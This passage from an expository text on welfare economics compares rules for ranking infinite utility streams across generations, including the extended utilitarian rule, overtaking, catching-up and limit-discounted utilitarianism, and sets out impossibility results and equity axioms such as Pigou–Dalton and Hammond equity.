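Most writers take Q to be the group of fixed-step permutations. A permutation is fixed-step if we can cut the future into consecutive blocks of equal length so that levels move only within blocks. Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on uses blocks of two. Turning (3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, ...) into (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, ...) uses blocks of three. Performing one after the other keeps every level within a block of six. Any two fixed-step permutations combine into another in the same way. Rearranging only the first ten generations is also fixed-step, since we can use blocks of ten and change only the first. Swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on is not fixed-step,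 because for any block length k, one block ends at generation 2k, which would have to swap with generation 2k + 1 in the next block.

### Definition and theorem

Banerjee proposed the extended utilitarian rule in 2006.

**The extended utilitarian rule.** Stream x is at least as good as stream y if some permutation in Q turns x into a stream that is at least as good as y by the utilitarian rule.

Let Q be the fixed-step group. Swapping neighbours turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and back, so the two streams are equally good. If generation 1 had 1.5 instead of 1 in the first stream, that stream would be better.

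The rule can also combine an infinite rearrangement with transfers:

- x = (1, 9, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- y = (5, 5, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

Swapping neighbours from generation 3 onwards turns x into (1, 9, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first two generations have a total of 10 in both streams, and each later generation has the same level in both, so x and y are equally good.

The rule allows infinitely many generations to be rearranged, but only finitely many transfers. It does not rank (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), although each pair of neighbouring generations has a total of two units in both streams. The first stream still has infinitely many 0s and 2s after any rearrangement, so its tail always includes some generations that are worse off than in the second stream and others that are better off.

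Kamaga and Kojima proved the following.

**Theorem.** Let Q be any group of cyclic permutations that includes the finite ones. A social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto, Q-anonymity and incremental equity if and only if the extended utilitarian rule for Q is a subrelation of it.

One direction follows quickly from the paper's theorem about the utilitarian rule. Suppose a relation satisfies the three axioms, and x is better than y under the extended rule. Then some permutation in Q turns x into a stream x′ that is better than y under the utilitarian rule. In the relation, x′ is better than y by strong Pareto and incremental equity, and x is as good as x′ by Q-anonymity, so x is better than y by transitivity. The same steps work for ties.

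Most of the proof shows that the rule's rankings do not contradict each other. The rule is transitive because the utilitarian ranking of two streams does not change when we rearrange both in the same way, and because Q is a group. If one permutation takes x to a stream at least as good as y, and another takes y to a stream at least as good as z, then applying the first and then the second to x gives a stream at least as good as z.

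The rule must also never rank a stream above a rearrangement of itself that Q allows. Suppose a permutation in Q turned y into a stream that the utilitarian rule ranks above y. If infinitely many generations gained, each would belong to a finite loop that also contained a loser, so there would be infinitely many losers. This is impossible because the utilitarian rule permits only finitely many. If the two streams differed in only finitely many places, those generations would have the same levels in a different order. Their totals would be equal, so the rule would not rank either stream above the other.

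Banerjee defined the rule only for groups of fixed-step permutations, and characterized it by Strong Pareto, Q-anonymity and partial translation scale invariance. The argument above relies only on closed loops and the group property, so Kamaga and Kojima were able to extend Banerjee's result to every Q with these properties. They also gave a version with incremental equity.

The table shows what the axioms contribute to the least ranking that satisfies them, when Q is the fixed-step group.

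| Axioms | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | (1, 9, 3, 3, ...) and (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) | (1, 9, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (5, 5, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto and finite anonymity | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Strong Pareto and incremental equity | Unranked | Equally good | Unranked |
| Strong Pareto and Q-anonymity | Equally good | Unranked | Unranked |
| Strong Pareto, Q-anonymity and incremental equity | Equally good | Equally good | Equally good |

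Q-anonymity and incremental equity both imply finite anonymity, but neither implies the other. Q-anonymity is also not a utilitarian idea. Kamaga and Kojima proved parallel theorems that replace incremental equity with Pigou–Dalton equity and Hammond equity, which yield extended versions of the generalized Lorenz criterion and leximin, respectively. A supporter of leximin can therefore agree that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good while still preferring (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) to (1, 9, 3, 3, ...).

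### Choosing the group

The rule can rank more pairs when Q is larger, but the fixed-step group is not the largest possible Q. Lauwers compares a stream that has 1s only at generations 1, 6, 15, 28, ... with one that has them only at 3, 10, 21, 36, .... Turning one into the other requires moving the 1s by 2, 4, 6, 8, ... places. No fixed block length allows this, so the fixed-step rule cannot rank this pair. However, the permutation that swaps 1 and 3, 6 and 10, 15 and 21, and so on is cyclic, and a larger group can include it.

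Demichelis and colleagues construct explicit groups that contain all fixed-step permutations and other permutations too. In one group, the blocks grow longer and may end, for instance, at generations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Using fourth powers instead of squares gives a larger group, and using eighth powers gives an even larger one.

A group is maximal if adding any other cyclic permutation would produce a non-cyclic one. Lauwers proved that nobody can explicitly describe a maximal group that also contains, for each of its members, every rearrangement within that member's loops. The loops of a cyclic permutation divide the generations into finite sets. Choosing a maximal group means accepting or rejecting every possible division of this kind, without ever accepting two that would together link infinitely many generations. Mathematicians call such a collection of decisions an ultrafilter, and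 the proof that ultrafilters of this kind exist relies on the axiom of choice. Kamaga and Kojima therefore recommend the fixed-step group for practical use, even though a larger group would rank more streams.

The choice of Q can also change a verdict. Suppose that Q includes the swaps of generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, instead of 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Those swaps turn (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) for generation 1 and worse for nobody. Q-anonymity and Strong Pareto then make (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Basu and Mitra's theorem permits this group too, so Strong Pareto and the idea of Q-anonymity alone do not make the opening pair equally good. To get that result, we have to choose a group that pairs generation 1 with generation 2, and our main reason to choose it is the intuition about the opening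 pair that we wanted to explain.

### The conflict with stationarity

Koopmans's axioms for discounting include a condition that many economists want to keep even if they reject discounting.

**Stationarity.** If two streams give the first generation the same utility, dropping that generation and moving everyone else forward one place does not change how the two streams are ranked.

The utilitarian rule satisfies it, because a shared first entry adds the same amount to both totals, but the extended rule with fixed-step permutations does not. Lauwers shows why by adding a third stream to the opening pair, a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and c = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The third stream, b, swaps the levels of the first two generations in a, so b = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

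1. Both b and c are fixed-step rearrangements of a, so fixed-step anonymity makes all three streams equally good.
2. Both b and c begin with 0. Without that entry, b becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and c becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is a. By stationarity, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is as good as a, and therefore as good as c.
3. But (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) gives generation 1 one unit more than c does and gives everyone else the same. By Strong Pareto it is better than c, which contradicts step 2.

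The underlying problem comes from stationarity. If a stationary ranking is indifferent to swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, it must also be indifferent to swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. But a ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto cannot be indifferent to both sets of swaps.

Stationarity allows some infinite rearrangements. Demichelis and colleagues describe a group of permutations that is compatible with both stationarity and Strong Pareto. It includes, for example, the permutation that swaps 4 and 5, 9 and 10, 16 and 17, and so on. Shifting these swaps by one place and combining them with the originals creates only loops of three, such as 4, 5 and 6. If Q is this group, the extended utilitarian rule is also stationary, because the utilitarian rule is stationary and ignores finite rearrangements. But every permutation in the group leaves infinitely many generations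 in place, so the rule still cannot rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Demichelis and colleagues suspect that all permutations compatible with stationarity and Strong Pareto have this limitation.

### Keeping stationarity or giving it up

Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, keep stationarity and leave the opening pair unranked. They argue that if every generation ranks the future by the same rule, society can stick to its plans only if the rule is stationary. Suppose that generation 1 will have 0 whatever happens, and that there are two plans for generation 2 onwards:

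- Plan A: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- Plan B: (0.1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

In generation 1's time, the full streams are (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) under plan A and (0, 0.1, 1, 0, 1, ...) under plan B. Swapping neighbours in plan A gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which matches plan B from generation 3 onwards and totals 1 unit instead of 0.1 over the first two generations. The extended rule with fixed-step permutations therefore favours plan A. One generation later, the first 0 has dropped out of both streams, leaving (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) under plan A and (0.1, 1, 0, 1, ...) under plan B. Swapping neighbours now turns plan A into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is 0.1 units behind plan B. The same rule now favours plan B, although generation 1 foresaw everything that has happened.

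Asheim and colleagues also want the ranking to stay the same when we renumber the generations in both streams in the same way, because the order in which we count generations should not matter if we treat them equally. The extended rule can fail this test. By the fixed-step version, (1.5, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Renumbering both along Fleurbaey and Michel's chain gives (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Swapping neighbours in the second stream from generation 3 onwards turns it into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is 1.5 units ahead. The ranking has reversed, although each generation has the same level as before under a new number. A defender of the extended rule could answer that generations have a natural order, which the renumbering ignores. But that answer is awkward for someone who introduced Q-anonymity to make position in time irrelevant.

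Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) argue against stationarity in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*. They argue that a stationary ranking that is sensitive to the interests of the present is less sensitive to the interests of everyone who comes later. They cite a result of the economist Bhaskar Dutta about the opening pair, a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and c = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). If a ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and stationarity compares the two at all, it must rank a higher. The proof uses no anonymity axiom. Suppose that c is at least as good as a.

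1. Put a 0 in front of both. By stationarity, (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is at least as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is c.
2. Since c is at least as good as a, (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is at least as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
3. But generation 1 is worse off in (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and nobody is better off, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

So a rule that satisfies stationarity must either leave this pair unranked or prefer the stream whose units arrive sooner. Anyone who is sure that the streams are equally good therefore has a reason to reject stationarity.

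Asheim and colleagues acknowledge that giving it up causes a problem. If each generation applies the same rule from its own date, later generations will sometimes abandon the plan, as in the example with plans A and B, and choosing a policy becomes a game between generations. If later generations keep the original ranking, their choices depend on what has already happened. Generation 2 would have to keep plan A because generation 1, with which the rule had paired it, got 0.

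These reversals occur only in pairs that the utilitarian rule leaves unranked. When the utilitarian rule ranks a pair, the extended rule ranks it the same way, and removing a shared first generation does not change the ranking. Incremental equity is therefore compatible with either side of the dispute.

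## Rules that rank more streams, and the limits on a complete ranking

The extended utilitarian rule ranks extra pairs by letting generations trade places. Another family of rules leaves every generation where it is and follows the running totals. For two streams x and y, let Lₙ be the lead that x has built up by generation n:

Lₙ = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + ... + (xₙ − yₙ)

The utilitarian rule ranks x at least as high as y if, for some n, x's total lead over y across the first n generations is zero or more and no later generation does worse in x. The rules in this family drop the condition on later generations and depend instead on how the lead behaves in the long run.

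### Overtaking and catching-up

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, define the two best-known rules as follows.

**Overtaking.** Stream x is at least as good as y if Lₙ ≥ 0 for every n from some generation onwards.

Under the **catching-up** rule, stream x is at least as good as y if lim inf Lₙ ≥ 0. This means that for every ε > 0, the lead Lₙ eventually stays above −ε.

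Both rules satisfy incremental equity. For example, if x and y differ only by a transfer between generations 2 and 7, the lead is zero from generation 7 onwards. Both also satisfy Strong Pareto, so by Kamaga and Kojima's theorem they agree with the utilitarian rule on every pair it ranks.

Both rules also rank the troublesome pair (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first stream's lead over the second is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. It never falls below zero, so the first stream is at least as good as the second. The second stream's lead over the first is −1, 0, −1, 0, and so on. It keeps returning to −1, so the second stream is not at least as good as the first. The first is therefore better.

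Authors use these names differently. Kamaga and Kamijo (2009), in *Intergenerational equity and consensus among generations*, use "overtaking" for a stricter rule, which they trace to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. This rule ranks x above y only if the lead is strictly positive from some generation onwards, and treats them as equally good only if the lead is exactly zero from some generation onwards. A lead that alternates between 1 and 0 meets neither condition, so the rule leaves the pair unranked.

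### Discounting that fades away

Jonsson and Voorneveld propose a third rule. It counts each generation δ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1, and adds up the discounted differences between the streams. It then lets δ rise towards 1.

Under **limit-discounted utilitarianism**, stream x is at least as good as stream y if the sum (x₁ − y₁) + δ(x₂ − y₂) + δ²(x₃ − y₃) + ... has a lower limit of zero or more as δ approaches 1 from below.

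With δ = 0.99, generation 51 counts about 0.6 times as much as generation 1, and with δ = 0.9999 it counts 0.995 times as much. As δ approaches 1, the weights of any two generations become equal, so the rule satisfies incremental equity even though every step of the calculation uses discounting.

For the alternating pair, the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., and the discounted sum is

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... = 1/(1 + δ)

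This is about 0.526 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.503 when δ is 0.99, and it approaches one half as δ approaches 1. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is therefore better by half a unit.

Half a unit is also the average of the first stream's lead, which is 1 after odd-numbered generations and 0 after even-numbered ones. It is the midpoint between the lead found by someone who checks the totals only after odd-numbered generations and the tie found by someone who checks only after even-numbered ones. Whenever the lead is bounded and has a long-run average, limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks x above y if that average is positive and below y if it is negative.

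### The compensation principle

Jonsson and Voorneveld support this verdict with an axiom about delay. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) delayed by one generation, with a new generation at 0 added in front. The axiom concerns how much the new generation would need to make up for the delay.

Under the compensation principle, a stream with a long-run average remains equally good if we postpone it by one generation and give that average to the new first generation.

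For a constant stream such as (3, 3, 3, ...), Strong Pareto already gives this answer, because adding any amount other than 3 at the front makes the first generation better or worse off and leaves the rest unchanged. The average of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is 1/2, so the principle makes (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By Strong Pareto, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is worse than both.

Another argument for the average, which does not start from limits, assumes that some amount c makes up for the delay and that the ranking satisfies stationarity. Under stationarity, we can add or remove a first generation that two streams share without changing how they rank.

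1. By assumption, (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).
2. Put another c in front of both. By stationarity, (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is as good as (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and therefore as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).
3. The first and last streams in step 2 differ only in the first two generations, who have 2c in one and 1 in the other. Incremental equity and Strong Pareto make them equally good only if 2c = 1.

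So anyone who accepts these three axioms must either use one half or deny that any amount compensates exactly. The argument gives no reason to think such an amount exists, and a supporter of the utilitarian rule can deny that it does without contradiction.

The principle, Strong Pareto and additivity together determine a large part of the ranking. Additivity is invariance for all pairs, including those that differ in infinitely many generations. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that every relation with these three properties agrees with limit-discounted utilitarianism on every pair whose differences either have a finite sum or eventually repeat in a cycle.

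### What each rule gives up

Jonsson and Voorneveld check four rules against seven axioms. All four satisfy Strong Pareto, additivity, finite anonymity and stationarity, but they differ on the other three. *Total utility* requires that if the differences between two streams have a finite sum, the sign of that sum decides the ranking. *Consistency with finite futures* requires that stream x be at least as good as stream y if x is still at least as good when both streams are set to zero after any late enough generation.

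| Rule | Total utility | Consistency with finite futures | Compensation principle | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | No | No | Unranked |
| Overtaking | No | Yes | No | First is better |
| Catching-up | Yes | Yes | No | First is better |
| Limit-discounted | Yes | Yes | Yes | First is better |

The first three rules differ on some streams with finite sums. Compare (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) with the same stream postponed by one generation, (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...). Both add up to 1. The first stream's running total is ahead by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, a lead that approaches zero but never reaches it. Overtaking therefore ranks the first stream higher, while catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism treat the two as equally good. The utilitarian rule cannot rank them, because the first stream's running total is always ahead but every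 generation after the first does better in the second stream. Overtaking's ranking is hard to defend on utilitarian grounds, since the first stream's only advantage is that its benefits arrive sooner.

Limit-discounted utilitarianism has a "yes" in every column, but it also has a drawback. It sometimes ranks two streams as equal when another rule strictly prefers one of them. Suppose that only generations 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on have 1, and everyone else has 0. Under the overtaking and catching-up rules, postponing this stream makes it worse. The limit-discounted rule ranks the postponed stream as equally good, because the 1s become so rare that the stream's average is zero.

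The rule is also incomplete. Jonsson and Voorneveld build a stream whose running total is 1 except during long stretches at 0, which last from generation 24 to 47, from 120 to 239, and so on. The stretches are so long that the discounted value keeps swinging between 3/4 and 1 as δ rises. The rule therefore cannot compare this stream with one that gives 0.9 to generation 1 and nothing to anyone else.

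### A gain for every later generation

Kamaga and Kamijo object to overtaking because it can go against the interests of the whole future. Their example is:

- x = (1, 1/8, 1/32, 1/128, ...)
- y = (0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, ...)

Every generation after the first is twice as well off in y as in x. But x's lead in cumulative well-being starts at 1 and falls only to 5/6, so all versions of overtaking rank x higher, as do catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism.

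Kamaga and Kamijo anticipate the easy utilitarian reply that the first generation loses a whole unit in y, while all the later gains together come to only 1/6. They answer with a second pair, (3/4, 3/4, 3/4, ...) and (1/4, 1, 7/8, 13/16, ...). Here the first generation's loss of 1/2 equals the sum of the later gains, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., but overtaking still ranks the first stream higher because its lead in the running total never quite reaches zero. This second example is the stronger one against overtaking, but it doesn't count against catching-up or the limit-discounted rule, which treat the two streams as equally good.

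Kamaga and Kamijo state the objection as an axiom. If only generation 1 does better in x and every later generation does better in y, then x must not be better than y. They prove that no social welfare relation can satisfy this axiom together with Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and *weak preference continuity*. The last condition requires x to be better than y if, for every n, the stream that follows x up to generation n and y afterwards is better than y.

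The proof uses the first pair. Take n = 4 and follow x for four generations and y from then on:

1. The combined stream is (1, 1/8, 1/32, 1/128, 1/256, ...). By finite anonymity, it is as good as (1/128, 1, 1/8, 1/32, 1/256, ...).
2. In y, the first four generations have 0, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Each of them does better in the rearranged stream, and everyone later has the same, so by Strong Pareto the combined stream is better than y.
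3. The same rearrangement works for every n, so by weak preference continuity x is better than y, which the new axiom forbids.

None of these steps involves adding up utilities, so versions of overtaking based on leximin face the same conflict. The conflict comes from inferring that what holds at every finite cut-off also holds for the endless stream.

Kamaga and Kamijo's own proposal, the *consensus utilitarian* rule, avoids that inference. It ranks x at least as high as y if we can cut the future into blocks of some fixed length so that x's total is at least as large as y's in every block. With blocks of two, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good, and so are (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). The extended utilitarian rule with fixed-step permutations leaves the second pair unranked. The consensus rule does not rank the pair in the objection, because x has the larger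 total in the first block and y has the larger total in all the others. Since the consensus rule ranks the two alternating streams of 1s and 0s as equally good and satisfies Strong Pareto, it must violate stationarity.

Kamaga and Kojima (2007), in *On the leximin and utilitarian overtaking criteria with extended anonymity*, prove that no rule can combine the tie between the alternating streams with the reasoning behind catching-up. The streams are level if we cut them off at an even generation, and the first is ahead if we cut them off at an odd one. Catching-up's form of consistency then makes the first stream better, which contradicts the tie. Strict overtaking avoids the contradiction because it does not rank two streams when the lead keeps returning to zero, and Kamaga and Kojima extend it to rules that count the alternating streams as equally good.

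### Whether the order of generations may matter

Overtaking, catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism all track one stream's cumulative lead over another in order of time. Asheim and colleagues, in their study of infinite populations, show that the ranking can depend on this order, even though reordering the generations changes no one's utility. If the generations are listed in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., with two odd numbers before each even one, the alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) become (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...). The first stream's lead is then 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, ..., which grows without limit. If two even numbers come before each odd one, the second stream's lead grows without limit instead.

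Goodman and Lederman think this dependence conflicts with Ramsey's impartiality. They add that a single generation might contain infinitely many people, with no natural sequence. They therefore require the following.

**Permutation invariance** means that if x is at least as good as y, this remains true after we renumber the generations in both streams in the same way.

Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee call the condition relative anonymity. Unlike strong anonymity, it is compatible with Strong Pareto, but the two conditions together determine how the alternating streams a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and c = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) compare.

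1. Suppose a is better than c. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns a into c and c into a. By permutation invariance c is then better than a, a contradiction. The same argument shows that c cannot be better.
2. Suppose they are equally good. Take generation 1's unit away from a, which leaves b = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By Strong Pareto a is better than b, so c is better than b too.
3. Swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on turns c into b and b into c. By permutation invariance b is better than c, which is another contradiction.

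The pair must therefore stay unranked. This argument, which Goodman and Lederman credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell, rules out both the half-unit advantage and the tie.

This conclusion is hard to accept. Suppose that in one stream 999 of every thousand generations are at 1 and the last is at 0, and that a second stream has those values reversed. The same steps show that these streams must also be unranked, though nearly everyone would choose the first. A defender of overtaking can reply that generations, unlike people scattered through space, come in an order we did not invent, and that this order makes the share of generations who live well meaningful.

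Which side is right depends partly on what the entries stand for, and Asheim and colleagues distinguish three cases. If each entry is a representative person for one generation, time supplies an order, and we can match the entries of the two streams. If each entry is an individual, and the first generation has three people and the second has seven, we can still match each person with themselves, but there is no natural order in which to count the seven. Rules that depend on order then lose much of their appeal, but the utilitarian rule does not. If the choice also affects who is born, we have neither an order nor a match.

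For the third case, the rule sorts each stream from the worst-off person upwards and ignores differences above a cut-off, the lowest level around which infinitely many people cluster. In (2, 5, 9, 9, 9, ...) the cut-off is 9. If the rule adds up untransformed utilities, one more unit is equally good for the person at 2 or the person at 5, but makes no difference for a person at 9. Incremental equity therefore holds only below the cut-off. The rule also makes (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as good as (0, 0, 0, ...), which few people would accept when they can match the generations in the two streams.

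For matched streams, a supporter of incremental equity who accepts permutation invariance has very little choice of ranking. Goodman and Lederman's third axiom, *quasi-independence*, requires that if x is at least as good as y, then averaging each with a third stream, in the same proportions, preserves the ranking. On streams with only finitely many different levels, the utilitarian rule is both the largest relation that their axioms allow and the smallest that incremental equity and Strong Pareto allow, so it is the only relation that satisfies all four axioms.

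Someone who wants to rank more streams without relying on the order of generations can reject quasi-independence. Goodman and Lederman describe a relation that violates it and ranks (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because every gain is 2 and every loss is 1. Overtaking also ranks the first stream higher, but this depends on counting generations in order of time. If we count three even-numbered generations for each odd-numbered one, the second stream's total grows by one unit more than the first's in every round.

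### No score for every stream

A social welfare function gives each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no such function satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if we drop the continuity condition in Diamond's theorem. Incremental equity implies finite anonymity, so no such function satisfies both Strong Pareto and incremental equity either.

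The conflict arises even when utilities can only be 0 or 1. Because all the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence, we can assign a different one to each generation and leave none out.

1. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which a generation has 1 if its fraction is below r and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised to 1. By Strong Pareto y(r) has a higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores.
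2. Take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does and infinitely many more.
3. By finite anonymity, it makes no difference which generation received the extra 1 in y(r), so we can suppose that it was one of those infinitely many. Then x(s) is better than y(r) by Strong Pareto.
4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are not.

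*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extended the result to von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, which no social welfare function can preserve.

### A complete ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking can be complete without assigning scores, as Svensson's existence proof shows. The proof starts from the Suppes–Sen principle and ranks every remaining pair of streams without contradiction. Starting from the utilitarian rule instead gives complete rankings that also satisfy incremental equity, but there is no rule for deciding how to rank the remaining pairs.

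A complete ranking obtained from the axiom of choice exists, but nobody can fully describe it. Bertrand Russell illustrated the axiom with infinitely many pairs of boots and infinitely many pairs of socks. The rule "take the left one" selects a boot from each pair. The two socks in a pair look alike, so no such rule is available for them, but the axiom asserts that a selection exists anyway.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this is not specific to Svensson's method. If two streams are drawn at random, with each generation's utility falling anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that the first is better is undefined under any complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and even weak Pareto.

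1. Swapping finitely many entries never changes the ranking. By a theorem of probability, an event that such swaps cannot affect has probability 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, the second stream is as likely to be better as the first. Both probabilities cannot be 1, so both are 0, and two random streams almost certainly tie.
3. There must then be a stream z with which almost all streams tie. Take a collection that contains more than half of all streams and ties with z. Raise every generation in each of them by a small amount that shrinks over time, so that the raised streams also make up more than half. By weak Pareto, the raised streams are better than z.
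4. More than half of all streams tie with z and more than half are better than z, which is impossible.

Rules stated with sums, limits and comparisons, such as overtaking, always give such questions a definite probability. Zame concludes that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking of this kind, meaning that nobody can write down a definition and prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it picks out a ranking with the required properties. Lauwers reached a similar conclusion for streams of 0s and 1s at about the same time, by a different route.

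Zame's paper also wrongly asserts that every such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. A correction by Greinecker and Nielsen, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, constructs a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity and ranks one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs. The error does not affect Zame's result about explicit description, so we still cannot consult such a ranking to compare streams.

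If we also require permutation invariance, no complete ranking meets all the requirements, not even one we cannot describe, because the alternating pair must remain unranked. Every complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto therefore depends in some way on how we number the generations.

### Coarser scales and a weaker Pareto axiom

Weakening Strong Pareto partly removes these obstacles. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) replace it with a condition that ranks x above y if no generation is worse off in x and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that a social welfare function can satisfy both this condition and finite anonymity if and only if the set of possible utility levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, meaning a list of levels that rises forever in one direction and falls forever in the other.

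Any continuous scale contains such a list, for example ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... between 0 and 1. The scale 0, 1, 2, 3, ... does not, because every set of its levels has a lowest member, and neither does a scale with finitely many levels. Where such a list exists, Dubey and Laguzzi show that no complete ranking with the two properties has an explicit description either, so weakening the Pareto axiom this far does not help on a scale of real numbers.

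Where the list does not exist, they construct the function. On the scale 1, 2, 3, ..., it favours the stream with fewer generations at level 1. If both streams have the same finite number of generations at level 1, it compares the numbers at level 2, and so on. The function satisfies stationarity and is indifferent to every rearrangement, even of infinitely many generations. But it ranks (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) above (1, 9, 3, 3, ...), so it violates incremental equity.

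The long-run average respects incremental equity and gives a simpler function if utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the average never settles, we can use the lowest value to which it keeps returning as the score. If all but finitely many generations gain, each of them gains at least one unit, so the score rises by at least one. Gains for only finitely many generations still do not change the score.

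## The objection from inequality between generations

Suppose we have four units of well-being to give to one generation in the stream (1, 5, 3, 3, ...). Giving them to generation 1 produces (5, 5, 3, 3, ...), and giving them to generation 2 produces (1, 9, 3, 3, ...). Under incremental equity, the two results are equally good. Many people find this hard to accept, because generation 1 is the worst off in the stream and generation 2 is the best off. They think a unit matters more when it goes to a generation that is badly off.

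The objectors would favour generation 2 if the two generations traded places, so their objection does not depend on dates, and they can accept finite anonymity. They can also grant that both gains are four units. They deny only that the size of a gain alone determines how much it matters.

### Pigou–Dalton equity and Hammond equity

Two axioms turn the objection into a condition on rankings.

Under **Pigou–Dalton equity**, a utility stream becomes better if a better-off generation gives some of its utility to a worse-off one and remains at least as well off as the receiver, while every other generation's utility stays the same.

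In symbols, x is better than y if xᵢ = yᵢ + ε ≤ yⱼ − ε = xⱼ for some positive ε and the other entries agree. The idea originally concerned incomes. As Dubey and Laguzzi recount, the economist Arthur Pigou hinted at it in 1912. In 1920 Hugh Dalton stated that if only two people have incomes, a transfer from the richer to the poorer reduces inequality.

Suppose generation 2 gives four units to generation 1 in the stream (1, 9, 3, 3, ...). Under Pigou–Dalton equity, the resulting stream (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) is better than the original, but under incremental equity the two are equally good. These two axioms alone contradict each other, so no social welfare relation can satisfy both.

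The disagreement covers almost every transfer between these two generations. If generation 2 gives six units, the levels become 7 and 3. Pigou–Dalton equity does not apply directly, because the giver ends up worse off than the receiver. But finite anonymity makes (7, 3, 3, 3, ...) as good as (3, 7, 3, 3, ...), which a gift of two units produces. Someone who accepts both conditions therefore counts every gift of less than eight units as an improvement. They count a gift as neither better nor worse, as incremental equity requires, only when it is exactly eight units and so swaps the two levels.

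Under Hammond equity, a stream becomes better if the worse-off of two generations gains and the better-off one loses without falling below the other, while everyone else stays as they were.

The economist Peter Hammond proposed the axiom in 1976. It applies when yᵢ < xᵢ ≤ xⱼ < yⱼ, and generation i's gain need not match generation j's loss. It ranks (4, 4, 3, 3, ...) above (1, 9, 3, 3, ...), although one generation gains three units and the other loses five. It also ranks (1.01, 1.01, 3, 3, ...) above (1, 9, 3, 3, ...).

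Many papers use a weaker version, under which narrowing the gap makes the stream at least as good. This version does not contradict incremental equity by itself, since the ranking that makes all streams equally good satisfies both. But Bossert and colleagues show that it regains its full force alongside Strong Pareto. For (5, 5) and (1, 9), with everyone else at 3, their argument runs as follows:

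1. The gap in (3, 4) is narrower than in (1, 9), so (3, 4) is at least as good as (1, 9) by the weaker version.
2. Both generations do better in (5, 5) than in (3, 4), so (5, 5) is better by Strong Pareto, and therefore better than (1, 9) too.

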